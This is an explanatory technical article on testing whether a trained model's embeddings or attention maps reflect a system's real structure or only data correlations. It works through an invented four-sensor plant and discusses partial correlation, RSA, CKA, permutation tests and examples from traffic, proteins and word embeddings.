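# Testing whether a model has learned how a system works by comparing its internal similarities with data correlations

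## What is compared, and what would a match show?

A machine-learning model trained on many measurements of one system holds information about how those measurements relate to each other. The measurements might be sensor readings from a water plant, the activity of genes in a cell, or the positions of planets. Researchers extract this information and compare it with the statistical correlations in the data and with what people already know about how the parts of the system affect each other. When they find a match, they often conclude that the model has learned how the system works. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on which of the two the model matched and on how similar the two were to begin with.

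### Models, embeddings and attention

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A forecasting model for a water plant, for example, uses the last few readings from every sensor to estimate the next ones. Training compares each estimate with the actual readings and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many times over days or months of data. The data usually don't include the pipe layout, so any trace of it in the trained model must have come from the readings.

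Some of the parameters each belong to a single variable. In *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Deng and Hooi (2021) built a model that gives each sensor its own list of numbers, called a variable embedding. Each list has 64 numbers for a small water-treatment test plant and 128 for a larger one. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the model's other parameters. Deng and Hooi compare two sensors by treating their lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each sensor, the model keeps only the 15 or 30 others with the highest cosines and forecasts from those.

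Researchers can't be sure in advance what kind of similarity an embedding will capture. Deng and Hooi give the example of two water tanks, each with one sensor for the water level and one for the water quality. The two level sensors may behave alike because they are the same kind of instrument, while the two sensors in one tank may rise and fall together because they share the same water. An embedding is a long list of numbers, so it can capture both kinds of similarity. Researchers often just inspect the embeddings visually. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for irregularly timed hospital measurements, plots each embedding as a point on a plane so that clusters of related measurements are visible.

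An attention map differs because the model computes it afresh from the readings it is currently processing. When the model updates its representation of one variable, it mixes in information from the others, and the attention weights set the proportions. The forecasting model *iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns the whole recent history of each variable into one list of numbers, then derives two shorter lists from it, a "query" and a "key". To score variables i and j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j entry by entry and sums the results. It then turns the scores for each i into positive weights that add up to 1. With 137 solar plants, the map is a 137-by-137 table, and the weight that plant i puts on plant j can differ from the weight that j puts on i.

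### Three quantities and two claims

Each pair of variables has three distinct quantities. The learned similarity, S, is any score for the pair taken from the model's embeddings or attention. The data correlation, R, is the ordinary correlation between the two variables' recorded values, which can be computed without a model. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The reference structure, G, is independent knowledge of which variables connect or act on each other, such as a plant diagram or a list of which genes regulate which.

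The mechanism behind G is the process by which one variable changes another. The first variable acts on the second if forcing the first to a new value would change the second. R doesn't show whether this would happen, because it only measures how the two variables moved together while nobody interfered.

The claim that S resembles R is about statistics, while the claim that S resembles G is about the system. Liu and colleagues make the first claim for a case from their solar data. In an early layer of the model, the attention map looks much like the correlations of the input series, and in deeper layers it grows more like the correlations of the future series the model has to predict. Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021) test the second claim in *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting* by comparing the sensor networks that forecasting models learn with a network built from road distances.

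The two claims are easy to confuse. In a single sentence of their abstract, Deng and Hooi say that their model captures correlations between sensors and lets users work out the root cause of a fault. In their main case, a staged attack on the larger test plant, someone fed false readings into a flow sensor. The model made its largest error on a different signal, the status of a valve, and the attention weights there pointed to the flow sensor, among others. The valve controls that flow, so the link is physically real. But the two signals are also highly correlated in normal operation, so a model that had learned only correlations could have produced the same weights. The case is good evidence that the tool helps an operator, but it doesn't show which of the two claims is true.

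Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Engineers mostly want grounds for trusting a forecast or an alarm in plants with more sensors than people can watch, and for some of their purposes a match with the data is enough. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026), which concerns computer replicas of physical systems, describes a procedure for choosing encoders (models that turn raw series into lists of numbers). The procedure computes the similarities between all pairs of data items before and after encoding, correlates the two sets, and keeps the encoders with the highest correlations. The items are pieces of data rather than variables, but the logic is the same, and the whole aim is to preserve the similarities of the input.

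Scientists tend to want more than accurate forecasts. Zügner and colleagues note that a learned network can be valuable for the insight it gives into the system, even if it doesn't improve the forecast. This hope is explicit in biology. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that the developers of scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on the gene activity of millions of cells, both present reading gene networks from attention as a key application. It also reports that later studies used attention scores as a proxy for gene regulation without rigorous validation. A match with R is of little use for this purpose, because biologists could get R without the model.

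### Four sensors

A small invented system makes the difference concrete. Four sensors X, Y, Z and W record a plant. X could be the setting of a pump, Y the pressure in the main pipe, and Z and W the flows in two branches. X drives Y, and Y drives both Z and W:

Y = 0.8 X + noise
Z = 0.8 Y + noise
W = 0.8 Y + noise

The three noise terms are independent of each other and of X. All four variables are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so each noise term has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

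The correlation between two standardised variables is the average of their product, which is 0.8 for X and Y, for Y and Z, and for Y and W. For Z and W, the product (0.8 Y + noise) × (0.8 Y + noise) has only one term with a nonzero average, 0.64 Y², so their correlation is 0.64. Neither branch flow acts on the other. They move together because the same pressure feeds both. X and Z also have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but in this case X does affect Z, though only through Y. If an engineer forces X up by one unit, Z rises by 0.64 on average, whereas forcing Z up by one unit does not change W.

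Philosophers of science know the Z–W pattern from the work of Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* illustrates it with two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together, which suggests a shared source. A common cause "screens off" a correlation if holding the cause fixed makes the correlation disappear. The entry also gives the example of bread prices in Britain and water levels in Venice, which correlate because both have risen for centuries, though presumably neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

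Partial correlation is the statistical version of holding something fixed. To get the partial correlation of X and Z given Y, one predicts X from Y and Z from Y with straight-line fits, and correlates what is left over. With one variable held fixed there is a shortcut, which *Partial correlation analysis indicates causal relationships*, a study of the human genome, sets out: subtract from the correlation of the pair the product of their correlations with the third variable, then rescale. For X and Z given Y this is

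(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0 / 0.36 = 0.

The whole correlation of X and Z runs through Y. The same sum gives 0 for Z and W. For all six pairs, holding both remaining sensors fixed in the last column:

| Pair | Direct link in G | R | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y | yes | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Y–Z | yes | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Y–W | yes | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| X–Z | no | 0.64 | 0 |
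| X–W | no | 0.64 | 0 |
| Z–W | no | 0.64 | 0 |

Partial correlation recovers the layout here, but it has two limits. First, it can only hold measured variables fixed. Without a pressure sensor at Y, the best one could do for Z and W would be to hold X fixed, which leaves a partial correlation of 0.39 between two flows that do not affect each other. Second, partial correlations cannot show the direction of influence. X is the source and Z and W are endpoints, but swapping X with either of them would leave the numbers unchanged.

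The problem is also common in real systems. In brain imaging, researchers usually infer connections from the correlated activity of regions, but a third region can drive two others that do not interact. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* (Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation and cites tests suggesting that it produces thousands of false connections in many studies. The paper also reports that, with many variables and noisy recordings, partial correlations vary a good deal from one session to the next unless the method penalises complexity.

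### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher trains a model on data from the four sensors and measures S for the six pairs. S may agree with both R and G, with only one of them, or with neither. Agreement is a matter of degree, usually expressed as one score over all pairs, but the four extreme cases are worth considering separately.

- S agrees with both. This sounds like the best result and is the hardest to interpret. Sort the six pairs by R alone, and the three real links come first at 0.80, with the three others behind at 0.64. A model that had stored only correlations would rank the plant's links perfectly. Agreement with G therefore counts as evidence about mechanism only so far as S matches G better than R already does.

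- S agrees with R and disagrees with G. The likely reading is that the model has learned what moves together. Weaken the link from X to Y to 0.3 and strengthen the other two to 0.9, and Z and W correlate at 0.81 while X and Y, a real link, correlate at only 0.3. An S copied from R would now put a pair with no link far above a pair with one. The model may still forecast well, since Z really is a good guide to W for as long as the plant runs as usual.

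- S disagrees with R and agrees with G. In the original system, S would be clearly above zero for the three links and close to zero for the rest. This is the most interesting outcome, because the model would have separated direct from indirect relations. Partial correlation does the same without a neural network, however, so the researcher should check whether the model adds anything to it. The model may also have had G as an input. Graph WaveNet, the traffic model of Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, can use a road-distance network alongside the one it learns. Zügner and colleagues found that one model's learned network matched the road network strongly when its training included a term rewarding that match, and not otherwise.

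- S disagrees with both. The model may have learned little, or it may hold the relations somewhere other than where the researcher looked. S may also track a third kind of likeness, as with the level sensors in two separate tanks. Some researchers look for this on purpose: *Latent Structural Similarity Networks for Unsupervised Discovery in Multivariate Time Series* (2026) measures similarity on learned representations in order to catch series with similar dynamics that correlate only weakly at any given moment.

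### When the reference is itself a stand-in

All of this assumes that G is correct. It is correct for the invented plant, because the plant was built from known equations. In real systems, G is often only a proxy for the influences researchers want to know, so a disagreement between S and G could come from an error in either one.

Road traffic is the clearest case. The usual reference network gives two speed sensors a strong link if the road distance between them is short and drops the link beyond some cutoff. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that this assumes in advance how far influence reaches. The network can also lose direction, because traffic on a one-way road carries a disturbance downstream, but a symmetric distance doesn't distinguish downstream from upstream. *Incrementally Improving Graph WaveNet Performance on Traffic Prediction* (2019)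 adds that two sensors can be close together on a route that hardly anyone drives. Wu and colleagues note more generally that a network can include connections where there is no dependence and omit dependences that are real. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which compiles up to 27 years of Californian traffic records, warns that the networks in its own dataset encode geographic proximity, which may not match how the roads connect. Zügner and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when they write about such networks.

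The reference lists for genes are flawed mostly because they leave out true links. Kendiukhov notes that the standard lists of regulatory links, TRRUST and DoRothEA, contain only a fraction of the true ones, and that regulation differs between contexts. If a model learned a real link that no list contains, the comparison would count it as an error. For the brain, Peterson and colleagues use the white-matter tracts visible in scans, reasoning that a direct functional connection should need a physical one. They call this target informative but imperfect, so they add a second comparison with simulated networks, where the true connections are known exactly but the brain activity is only simulated.

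## How is the comparison carried out?

To compare a model with data or with a plant diagram, a researcher needs two lists of numbers, each with one entry per pair of variables, and a score for how well the lists agree. Computing the score takes one line of code. Most of the decisions that can change the result come earlier, when the researcher turns the trained model into a list.

### Reading similarities out of the model

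Variable embeddings are the easiest to extract because they are parameters of the trained model. The researcher copies out one list of numbers per variable and needs no data to do so.

Attention changes with the input, so the researcher runs the model on a set of recordings, saves the attention map from each run and usually averages the maps. The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models and many forecasting models. Each variable i has a query qᵢ and a key kᵢ, both lists of d numbers, and the weight that i puts on j is

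aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dot denotes the dot product (the sum of entry-by-entry products), and the sum in the denominator runs over all variables m, including i. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate, because the dot product of two long lists tends to be large, and large scores would put nearly all the weight on one variable. The model then uses the weights to average a third set of lists, the values. The usual notation for the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values.

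A model produces many such maps. The encoder (input-reading half) of the original transformer has 6 layers with 8 attention heads each, and every head has its own queries and keys, so a single input gives 48 maps. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head would average together patterns that separate heads can keep apart. Averaging all 48 maps afterwards also blends these patterns, but a researcher can instead report one layer or pick out particular heads.

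Work on proteins shows how much this choice matters. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, studies models trained on amino acid sequences. The reference structure is a yes/no map of contacts, meaning pairs of positions within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein. Thorstenson ranks the heads by how well each one identifies contacts in 10 proteins of known structure, takes an unweighted average of the best few, and tests it on other proteins. On 29 proteins chosen to be unlike the model's training data, this average beat a much slower method by 9 percentage points. The slower method substitutes every other amino acid at every position and records how the model's predictions change. Further tests showed that the gain came from selecting the heads, not from averaging them. Earlier work that Thorstenson cites found that 6 of the 480 heads in another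 protein model carried most of the contact signal, so a plain average over all 480 could easily have obscured it.

Selecting heads this way requires separate sets of labelled cases for choosing the heads and testing them. Protein researchers have thousands of proteins to divide up, but an engineer with one water plant has only one diagram. If she picks the heads that match the diagram best and then reports how well they match it, she has used the same evidence twice. To avoid this, she can fix the layer and heads in advance or include the selection step in the significance test described below.

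### One number per pair

Attention gives each pair of sensors two weights, one in each direction. The common solution is to average them, S = (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/2, but this discards any information about direction. If G has arrows and the question concerns them, it is better to keep both weights and compare 12 ordered pairs of sensors instead of 6 unordered ones. In some models each position can only draw on earlier ones, so half of the attention map is empty. Thorstenson points out that averaging then halves the filled entries and doesn't change their ranking.

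A bigger problem is that each row adds up to 1, so every weight is a share. If sensor Z's scores, before the model turns them into weights, are 2 for Y, 1 for X, 1 for W and 0 for Z itself, the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If W is removed and the other scores stay the same, the weight on Y rises to 0.67, although nothing about Y and Z has changed. Weights from different rows are therefore not on a common scale. One can use the scores from before this step instead, or correct the map afterwards. Protein researchers commonly use the average-product correction, which subtracts from each entry the average of its row times the average of its column, divided by the average of the whole table. This removes the background level of a variable that receives weight from all the others.

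Embeddings need a rule for turning two lists u and v into one number. The usual one is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = Σ uₖvₖ / (√Σuₖ² · √Σvₖ²)

The dot product is the numerator of this fraction, so it also grows with the length of the lists. Euclidean distance, √Σ(uₖ − vₖ)², is smaller for more similar variables, so it needs a change of sign before being compared with correlations. The three measures can disagree about which variables are most similar. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and have a cosine of 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. But the distance is 2.24 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second, so (2, 4) is the closer match to (1, 2) by cosine, and (2, 1) is closer by distance. If all the lists have the same length, cosine and distance give the same ranking.

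### The data side

The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two recorded series after subtracting the mean of each. It measures how close their relation is to a straight line. Spearman's correlation first replaces each value with its rank, so it equals 1 whenever one series always rises with the other, even if the relation is curved. It is also less sensitive to a few extreme readings.

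Both versions compare readings taken at the same moment. But if water takes ten minutes to flow from the pump to a branch, the pump setting at noon should be compared with the branch flow at 12:10. A lagged correlation does this by pairing variable i at time t with variable j at time t + τ. Researchers can try several values of τ and keep the strongest correlation for each pair. The lagged table is no longer symmetric, so it is better suited to comparison with an attention map that keeps both directions.

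When S comes from attention weights, it makes sense to compare it with the absolute values of the correlations in R, because attention weights are never negative. For example, a valve that closes whenever the flow rises predicts the flow well, but its correlation with the flow is near −1. If a model uses the valve heavily, its large positive attention weight would seem to conflict with the negative correlation in R.

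### Scoring the match

The researcher takes only the entries above the diagonal from each of the two square tables. For n variables, each table has n(n − 1)/2 such entries, which is 6 for four sensors and 9,316 for the 137 solar plants mentioned earlier. The researcher must exclude the diagonal because every variable is perfectly similar to itself in both tables.

Suppose that a model trained on the four-sensor plant gives these learned similarities:

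| Pair | S | R | Direct link in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Y–Z | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Y–W | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1 |
| X–Z | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| X–W | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Z–W | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation between the S and R columns is 0.80 (0.93 if the diagonals are left in). The correlation between S and G is also 0.80, because in this plant R = 0.64 + 0.16 G for every pair, and stretching or shifting a column doesn't change a Pearson correlation. The two scores would be equal for any S, so they can't show whether the model has learned the correlations or the wiring.

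Other scores do no better here. When G is a yes/no list, the usual choice is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real link has a higher S than a randomly chosen pair without one. S and R both rank the real link higher in all 3 × 3 = 9 comparisons, so each has an AUROC of 1. R is therefore worth comparing with G before looking at the model. In the altered plant, where the link from X to Y is weak, the correlation between R and G is only 0.42 and R has an AUROC of 0.89, so a score for S could distinguish a match with G from a match with R.

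Many researchers prefer a rank correlation because they have no reason to expect a straight-line relationship between S and R. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends it for that reason in brain research, but warns that Spearman's correlation is biased towards tables that give many pairs the same value. In the paper's simulation, Spearman's correlation was higher for two crude tables, which only sorted items into categories, than for the table that had generated the data. A yes/no wiring list is similarly crude, so this effect may explain why S has a higher Spearman correlation with G than with a finely graded R. The paper suggests using Kendall's tau-a instead. This is the number of combinations of two entries that are in the same order in both tables, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of all combinations,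 including ties. For the four sensors, 9 of the 15 combinations are in the same order and the other 6 are ties in R, which gives 0.60, compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

### Two scores made for a different comparison

Two scores from neighbouring fields turn up often in this work. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, began in neuroscience. For each pair of inputs, such as two pictures, it computes the distance between the responses they evoke, once in a brain region and once in a model. It then correlates the two tables of distances, D₁ and D₂:

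RSA = ρ(upper triangle of D₁, upper triangle of D₂)

where ρ is usually Spearman's correlation. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who wanted to compare layers of different networks. It starts from two tables of similarities between n inputs, K and L:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²
CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

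Multiplying by H subtracts row or column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. CKA centres both similarity tables, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total so that a perfect match gives 1. If the similarities are dot products of centred lists in two data tables A and B, with one row per input, CKA equals ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

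Both methods normally compare inputs, not variables. For a water plant, an input would be one stretch of recordings from all sensors. A high score would mean that the model places similar stretches close together, but it would not show which sensors the model treats as alike. To compare sensors, one has to transpose the tables so that each row is a sensor. For RSA, this gives the procedure described above. CKA works less well for this purpose because it includes the diagonal. It gives 0.96 for the S and R of the four sensors, but a model that treated every pair of sensors as equally similar, and so had learned nothing about the plant, would still get 0.93.

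Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that ignores all invertible linear changes to a representation, as canonical correlation does, becomes useless once each embedding has at least as many numbers as there are items being compared. Embeddings of 64 numbers for a few dozen sensors meet that condition. CKA avoids this problem because, like cosine similarity, it ignores only rotations and overall rescaling.

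### Could the match be chance?

A correlation of 0.80 over six pairs might be luck. To find out, the researcher keeps S as it is, hands out the variable names in R at random, recomputes the score and repeats this K times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (K + 1)

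The added 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so p never reaches zero.

Four sensors have only 4! = 24 arrangements, few enough to try them all. R depends only on which sensor is in the middle, where Y starts. The 6 arrangements that keep Y there and swap X, Z and W do not change R, so they all score 0.80. With X in the middle the score is 0.27, and with Z or W it is −0.53. This gives p = 6/24 = 0.25. No set of learned similarities could give a lower p for this plant, because those 6 arrangements always score the same.

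The shuffle has to move whole variables because the six values of R aren't independent, since every sensor takes part in three of them. Shuffling the values freely would give a misleading p of 0.05, as 36 of the 720 possible orders would score 0.80. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for the test at 7 items, because 6 items have only 720 orders, and their software requires 20. Real sensor networks usually have enough sensors. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, a 2026 study, is typical of current practice in brain research. It uses cosine distances, a Spearman correlation of the off-diagonal entries and 1,000 shuffles of the labels.

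It also computes a noise ceiling, the highest score expected given how much the participants' brains differ. Engineers could do something similar by computing R separately for two halves of the recordings. If the two versions correlate at only 0.7, a model that scores 0.65 is close to the highest score it could be expected to get.

The test can also correct for the choice of layer. A researcher who tries twelve layers and reports the best has twelve chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the best score, and compare the real best score with these shuffled ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method, which would work equally well for choosing heads or time lags. The test's guarantee holds only if the labels would be interchangeable in the absence of any relation.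 This may not be true of sensors, which often come in kinds. Temperature sensors, for example, may resemble each other in both tables simply because they are temperature sensors. Gröger and colleagues advise restricted shuffles for grouped data, which here would mean swapping labels only between sensors of the same kind.

A small p-value shows only that S is related to R, or to G. Nili and colleagues call this a very low bar, because many different models will pass it. Label shuffling also can't show whether S matches G better than it matches R, because it simulates the case where S matches neither. To make that comparison, they compute both scores for each of at least 12 people and test the differences. The closest equivalent for a forecasting model would be to train a dozen copies from different random starting points, though all the copies would share the quirks of one plant's data.

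### Regression

A single correlation tests one explanation at a time, but regression can test several together. It predicts S from R, G and anything else the researcher suspects, and measures how much each one adds. This fails in the four-sensor plant, again because R and G are interchangeable, so the regression can't separate their contributions.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to study a model called TabPFNv2. The model receives a table in which some rows have known labels, such as patients with a diagnosis, and predicts the labels of the remaining rows. At layer 9 it puts most of its attention on a handful of labelled rows, and a vote among the labels, weighted by that attention, gives nearly the same predictions as the model. This doesn't explain why the model treats two rows as alike. One possible reason is simply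 that their raw numbers are close.

For each row to be predicted, Biloš and colleagues fitted the attention weights with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. Distance between the raw inputs accounted for 22% of the variation in attention (R-squared), on average over 49 datasets. Distance between the model's own representations one layer earlier accounted for 48%, and a fit with four measures, including both of these, reached 60%. Results varied widely between datasets, with raw distance accounting for almost nothing in one and 77% in another. The model computes its layer-9 attention from the layer-8 representations, so they should have some advantage. The low figure for raw distance is more informative, because it rules out the idea that the model just looks up the nearest rows in the original table. These similarities are between rows, not variables, but the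 same regression works for a table of sensors.

The fit shows only what the attention resembles. To test whether the attention matters, Biloš and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they replaced it with equal weights for all rows. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common label.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) subtract by regression instead. They predict each network's table of similarities from the similarities of the raw inputs and compare only the remainders. For sensors, this would mean regressing R out of both S and G and checking whether the remainders still agree. For the four-sensor plant, G would have no remainder to compare.

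### Judging by eye

Many papers skip these steps and show only a picture, either a plot of the embeddings, as in work on sensor networks, or two coloured maps side by side. Pictures are useful for deciding what to test, but Nili and colleagues treat them as purely descriptive because they show noise as readily as signal.

An older study of corn yields, *Learning county from pixels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), uses both maps and a table of correlations, but neither supports the conclusions it draws. Its model predicts the yield of a US county from 100 satellite pixels, using attention to weight each pixel. Many pixels mix corn with forest or other land, and Wang and colleagues hoped that attention would favour those containing only corn. They compared attention with the proportion of corn in each pixel and with five input features that describe vegetation and temperature. They rescaled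 each of these quantities to add up to 1 within a county, which made them comparable with attention weights. Attention had a correlation of 0.68 with the proportion of corn and of 0.45 to 0.53 with the five features. For four counties, they also point out that dark and light patches fall in the same places on the attention map and the corn map.

They conclude from the correlations with the features that the model assigns attention by learning them. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Greenness, leaf moisture and temperature also tend to vary together, so attention that depended on one of them would correlate with the others too, as with X and Z in the invented plant. A regression on all the features at once would have been a better test.

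The claim about corn is stronger but also has a gap. When Wang and colleagues replaced attention with weights based on each pixel's proportion of corn, the predictions got worse, with R-squared falling from 0.84 to 0.69 for 2022. They take this as a sign that attention measures the mixture better than their own calculation. It could equally mean that attention reflects something else that helps predict yield.

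## Why do learned representations mirror correlations in the data?

To predict one variable from others, a model has to use how they vary together. Training therefore normally produces some resemblance between S and R. For one simple kind of model, a short calculation shows what form this resemblance takes and which details of R are missing from S.

### Embeddings as a compressed table

Suppose training gives each variable a list of d numbers and adjusts the lists to bring the dot product of any two close to the association between their variables. The associations form a square table M, which could be R. If the lists are the rows of a table E, the dot products are the entries of EEᵀ, where Eᵀ is the transpose of E (E with its rows and columns swapped). Training then minimises the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of EEᵀ and M.

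The case d = 1 contains the main idea. Each variable i has a single number eᵢ, and the error is the sum of (eᵢeⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² over all i and j. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every eᵢ is zero, which gives

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼeⱼ = λeᵢ, where λ = Σⱼ eⱼ²

Multiplying M by the list e gives the same list multiplied by λ, so e is called an eigenvector of M and λ its eigenvalue. Substituting this into the error gives Σ Mᵢⱼ² − λ², so the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to λ. If each variable has more than one number, the second column of E is the eigenvector with the next-largest eigenvalue, scaled in the same way, and so on. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the variables, and its eigenvalue measures how much of M the pattern accounts for. A short embedding therefore compresses M by keeping only the patterns with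 the largest eigenvalues.

For the four sensors, the eigenvalues of R are 3.17, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.11. The leading eigenvector, once scaled, gives Y an embedding of 0.96 and each of the others 0.87. The dot products are 0.83 for Y with any other sensor and 0.75 for the remaining pairs, compared with correlations of 0.80 and 0.64. The real links still rank first, though by half the original margin. But every cosine is 1 because each embedding is a single positive number, so comparing these embeddings by cosine, as Deng and Hooi do with theirs, would not show which sensors are linked.

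A better fit doesn't necessarily bring the cosines closer to the correlations. If training ignored the diagonal of R, the numbers 1 for Y and 0.8 for each of the other sensors would match all six correlations perfectly, but the cosines would still be 1. Longer lists do bring them closer. With three numbers per sensor, the cosines are 0.87 between Y and each other sensor and 0.64 among the others, and with four numbers they equal the correlations in R.

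Compression also tends to discard the details that matter most for G. Partial correlations, which recovered this plant's layout, come from the inverse of R, where each eigenvector is weighted by 1/λ. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.11, which sets Y against the other three sensors, contributes most to the inverse but least to R, so a shorter embedding drops it first.

### From word counts to word embeddings

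Researchers worked out this theory for language, where the variables are words and the association is how often two words appear near each other. They started from the linguist Zellig Harris's hypothesis that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Early methods counted these co-occurrences and compressed the table of counts. The popular program word2vec instead learned its embeddings by training, and at first nobody knew exactly what it was optimising.

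In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, supplied the answer for word2vec's main method. Its training task is to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs, with k random pairs for each real one. The model turns the dot product x of the two words' lists into a probability that the pair is real, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text and would occur m times if words were scattered at random. Training then presents the pair about n times as real and km times as random, so the best probability is n/(n + km). The dot product that produces it is

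x = log(n/m) − log k

Computational linguists already used log(n/m) to measure association and called it pointwise mutual information. It is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts and 1.39 for a pair that occurs together four times as often. In effect, word2vec factorises a table of these values, shifted by a constant, without building the table. The equality is exact only if the lists are long enough. With shorter lists, training favours accuracy on frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg found that factorising the table directly did at least as well as word2vec on word similarity tests but worse on analogies.

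Later work examined the order in which models learn the patterns. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* solves a close approximation of word2vec using only the text's statistics and the training settings, and finds that the embeddings learn independent patterns one at a time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a simplified model of next-word prediction learns the largest patterns first. If sensor models learn the same way, stopping their training early should have much the same effect as shortening the lists.

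### Months on a circle

Language models place the twelve months on a circle, in calendar order. This looks like an understanding of the calendar, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from co-occurrence. They counted how often words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words with a vocabulary of 25,000. Their measure of association is

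Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and Pᵢ that of the single word. It is close to pointwise mutual information but always stays between −2 and 2.

The association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February have about the same association as November and December. Renaming every month as the next one therefore leaves the table M the same, so the dot products between the embeddings must stay the same too. A rotation can move each month's embedding to the next month's while preserving these dot products, and twelve repetitions of it must bring every month back to where it started. In a plane, a rotation by 30° does this, which spaces the months evenly around a circle.

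The algebra also shows why the circle dominates. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), where m is the number of the month and k is the number of cycles per year. Each k gives a cosine and sine pair with the same eigenvalue, except k = 6, which has only a cosine. Because association falls smoothly as the interval between months grows, the slowest waves, k = 1, have the largest eigenvalue once one subtracts the average embedding. These two waves are the coordinates of a circle. The next pair, k = 2, bends the circle up and down into a saddle.

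In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing the association between each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart still accounted for 87% of the variation. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

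### Years, places and large language models

Unlike months, which repeat in a cycle, years have a first and a last. For the years 1700 to 2020, Karkada and colleagues predict an open curve built from slow waves, and the embeddings follow it closely. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years don't co-occur with neighbouring years in the usual way.

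These waves also explain why a probe, a simple predictor trained on a model's internal numbers, can predict the year. A slow wave is almost a straight line over part of its length, so a weighted sum of a few waves can approximate the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more waves, and they confirm this by training probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and testing them on the rest.

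The same reasoning applies to places, but in two dimensions instead of one. Earlier studies had read cities' coordinates from language models, and Karkada and colleagues tested their explanation on the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that the association between two states depends only on the distance between them and calculated the resulting patterns, which change gradually across the map. Similar patterns appear in word embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, they had to set aside the strongest pattern, which separated states with two-part names, such as New York, from the rest.

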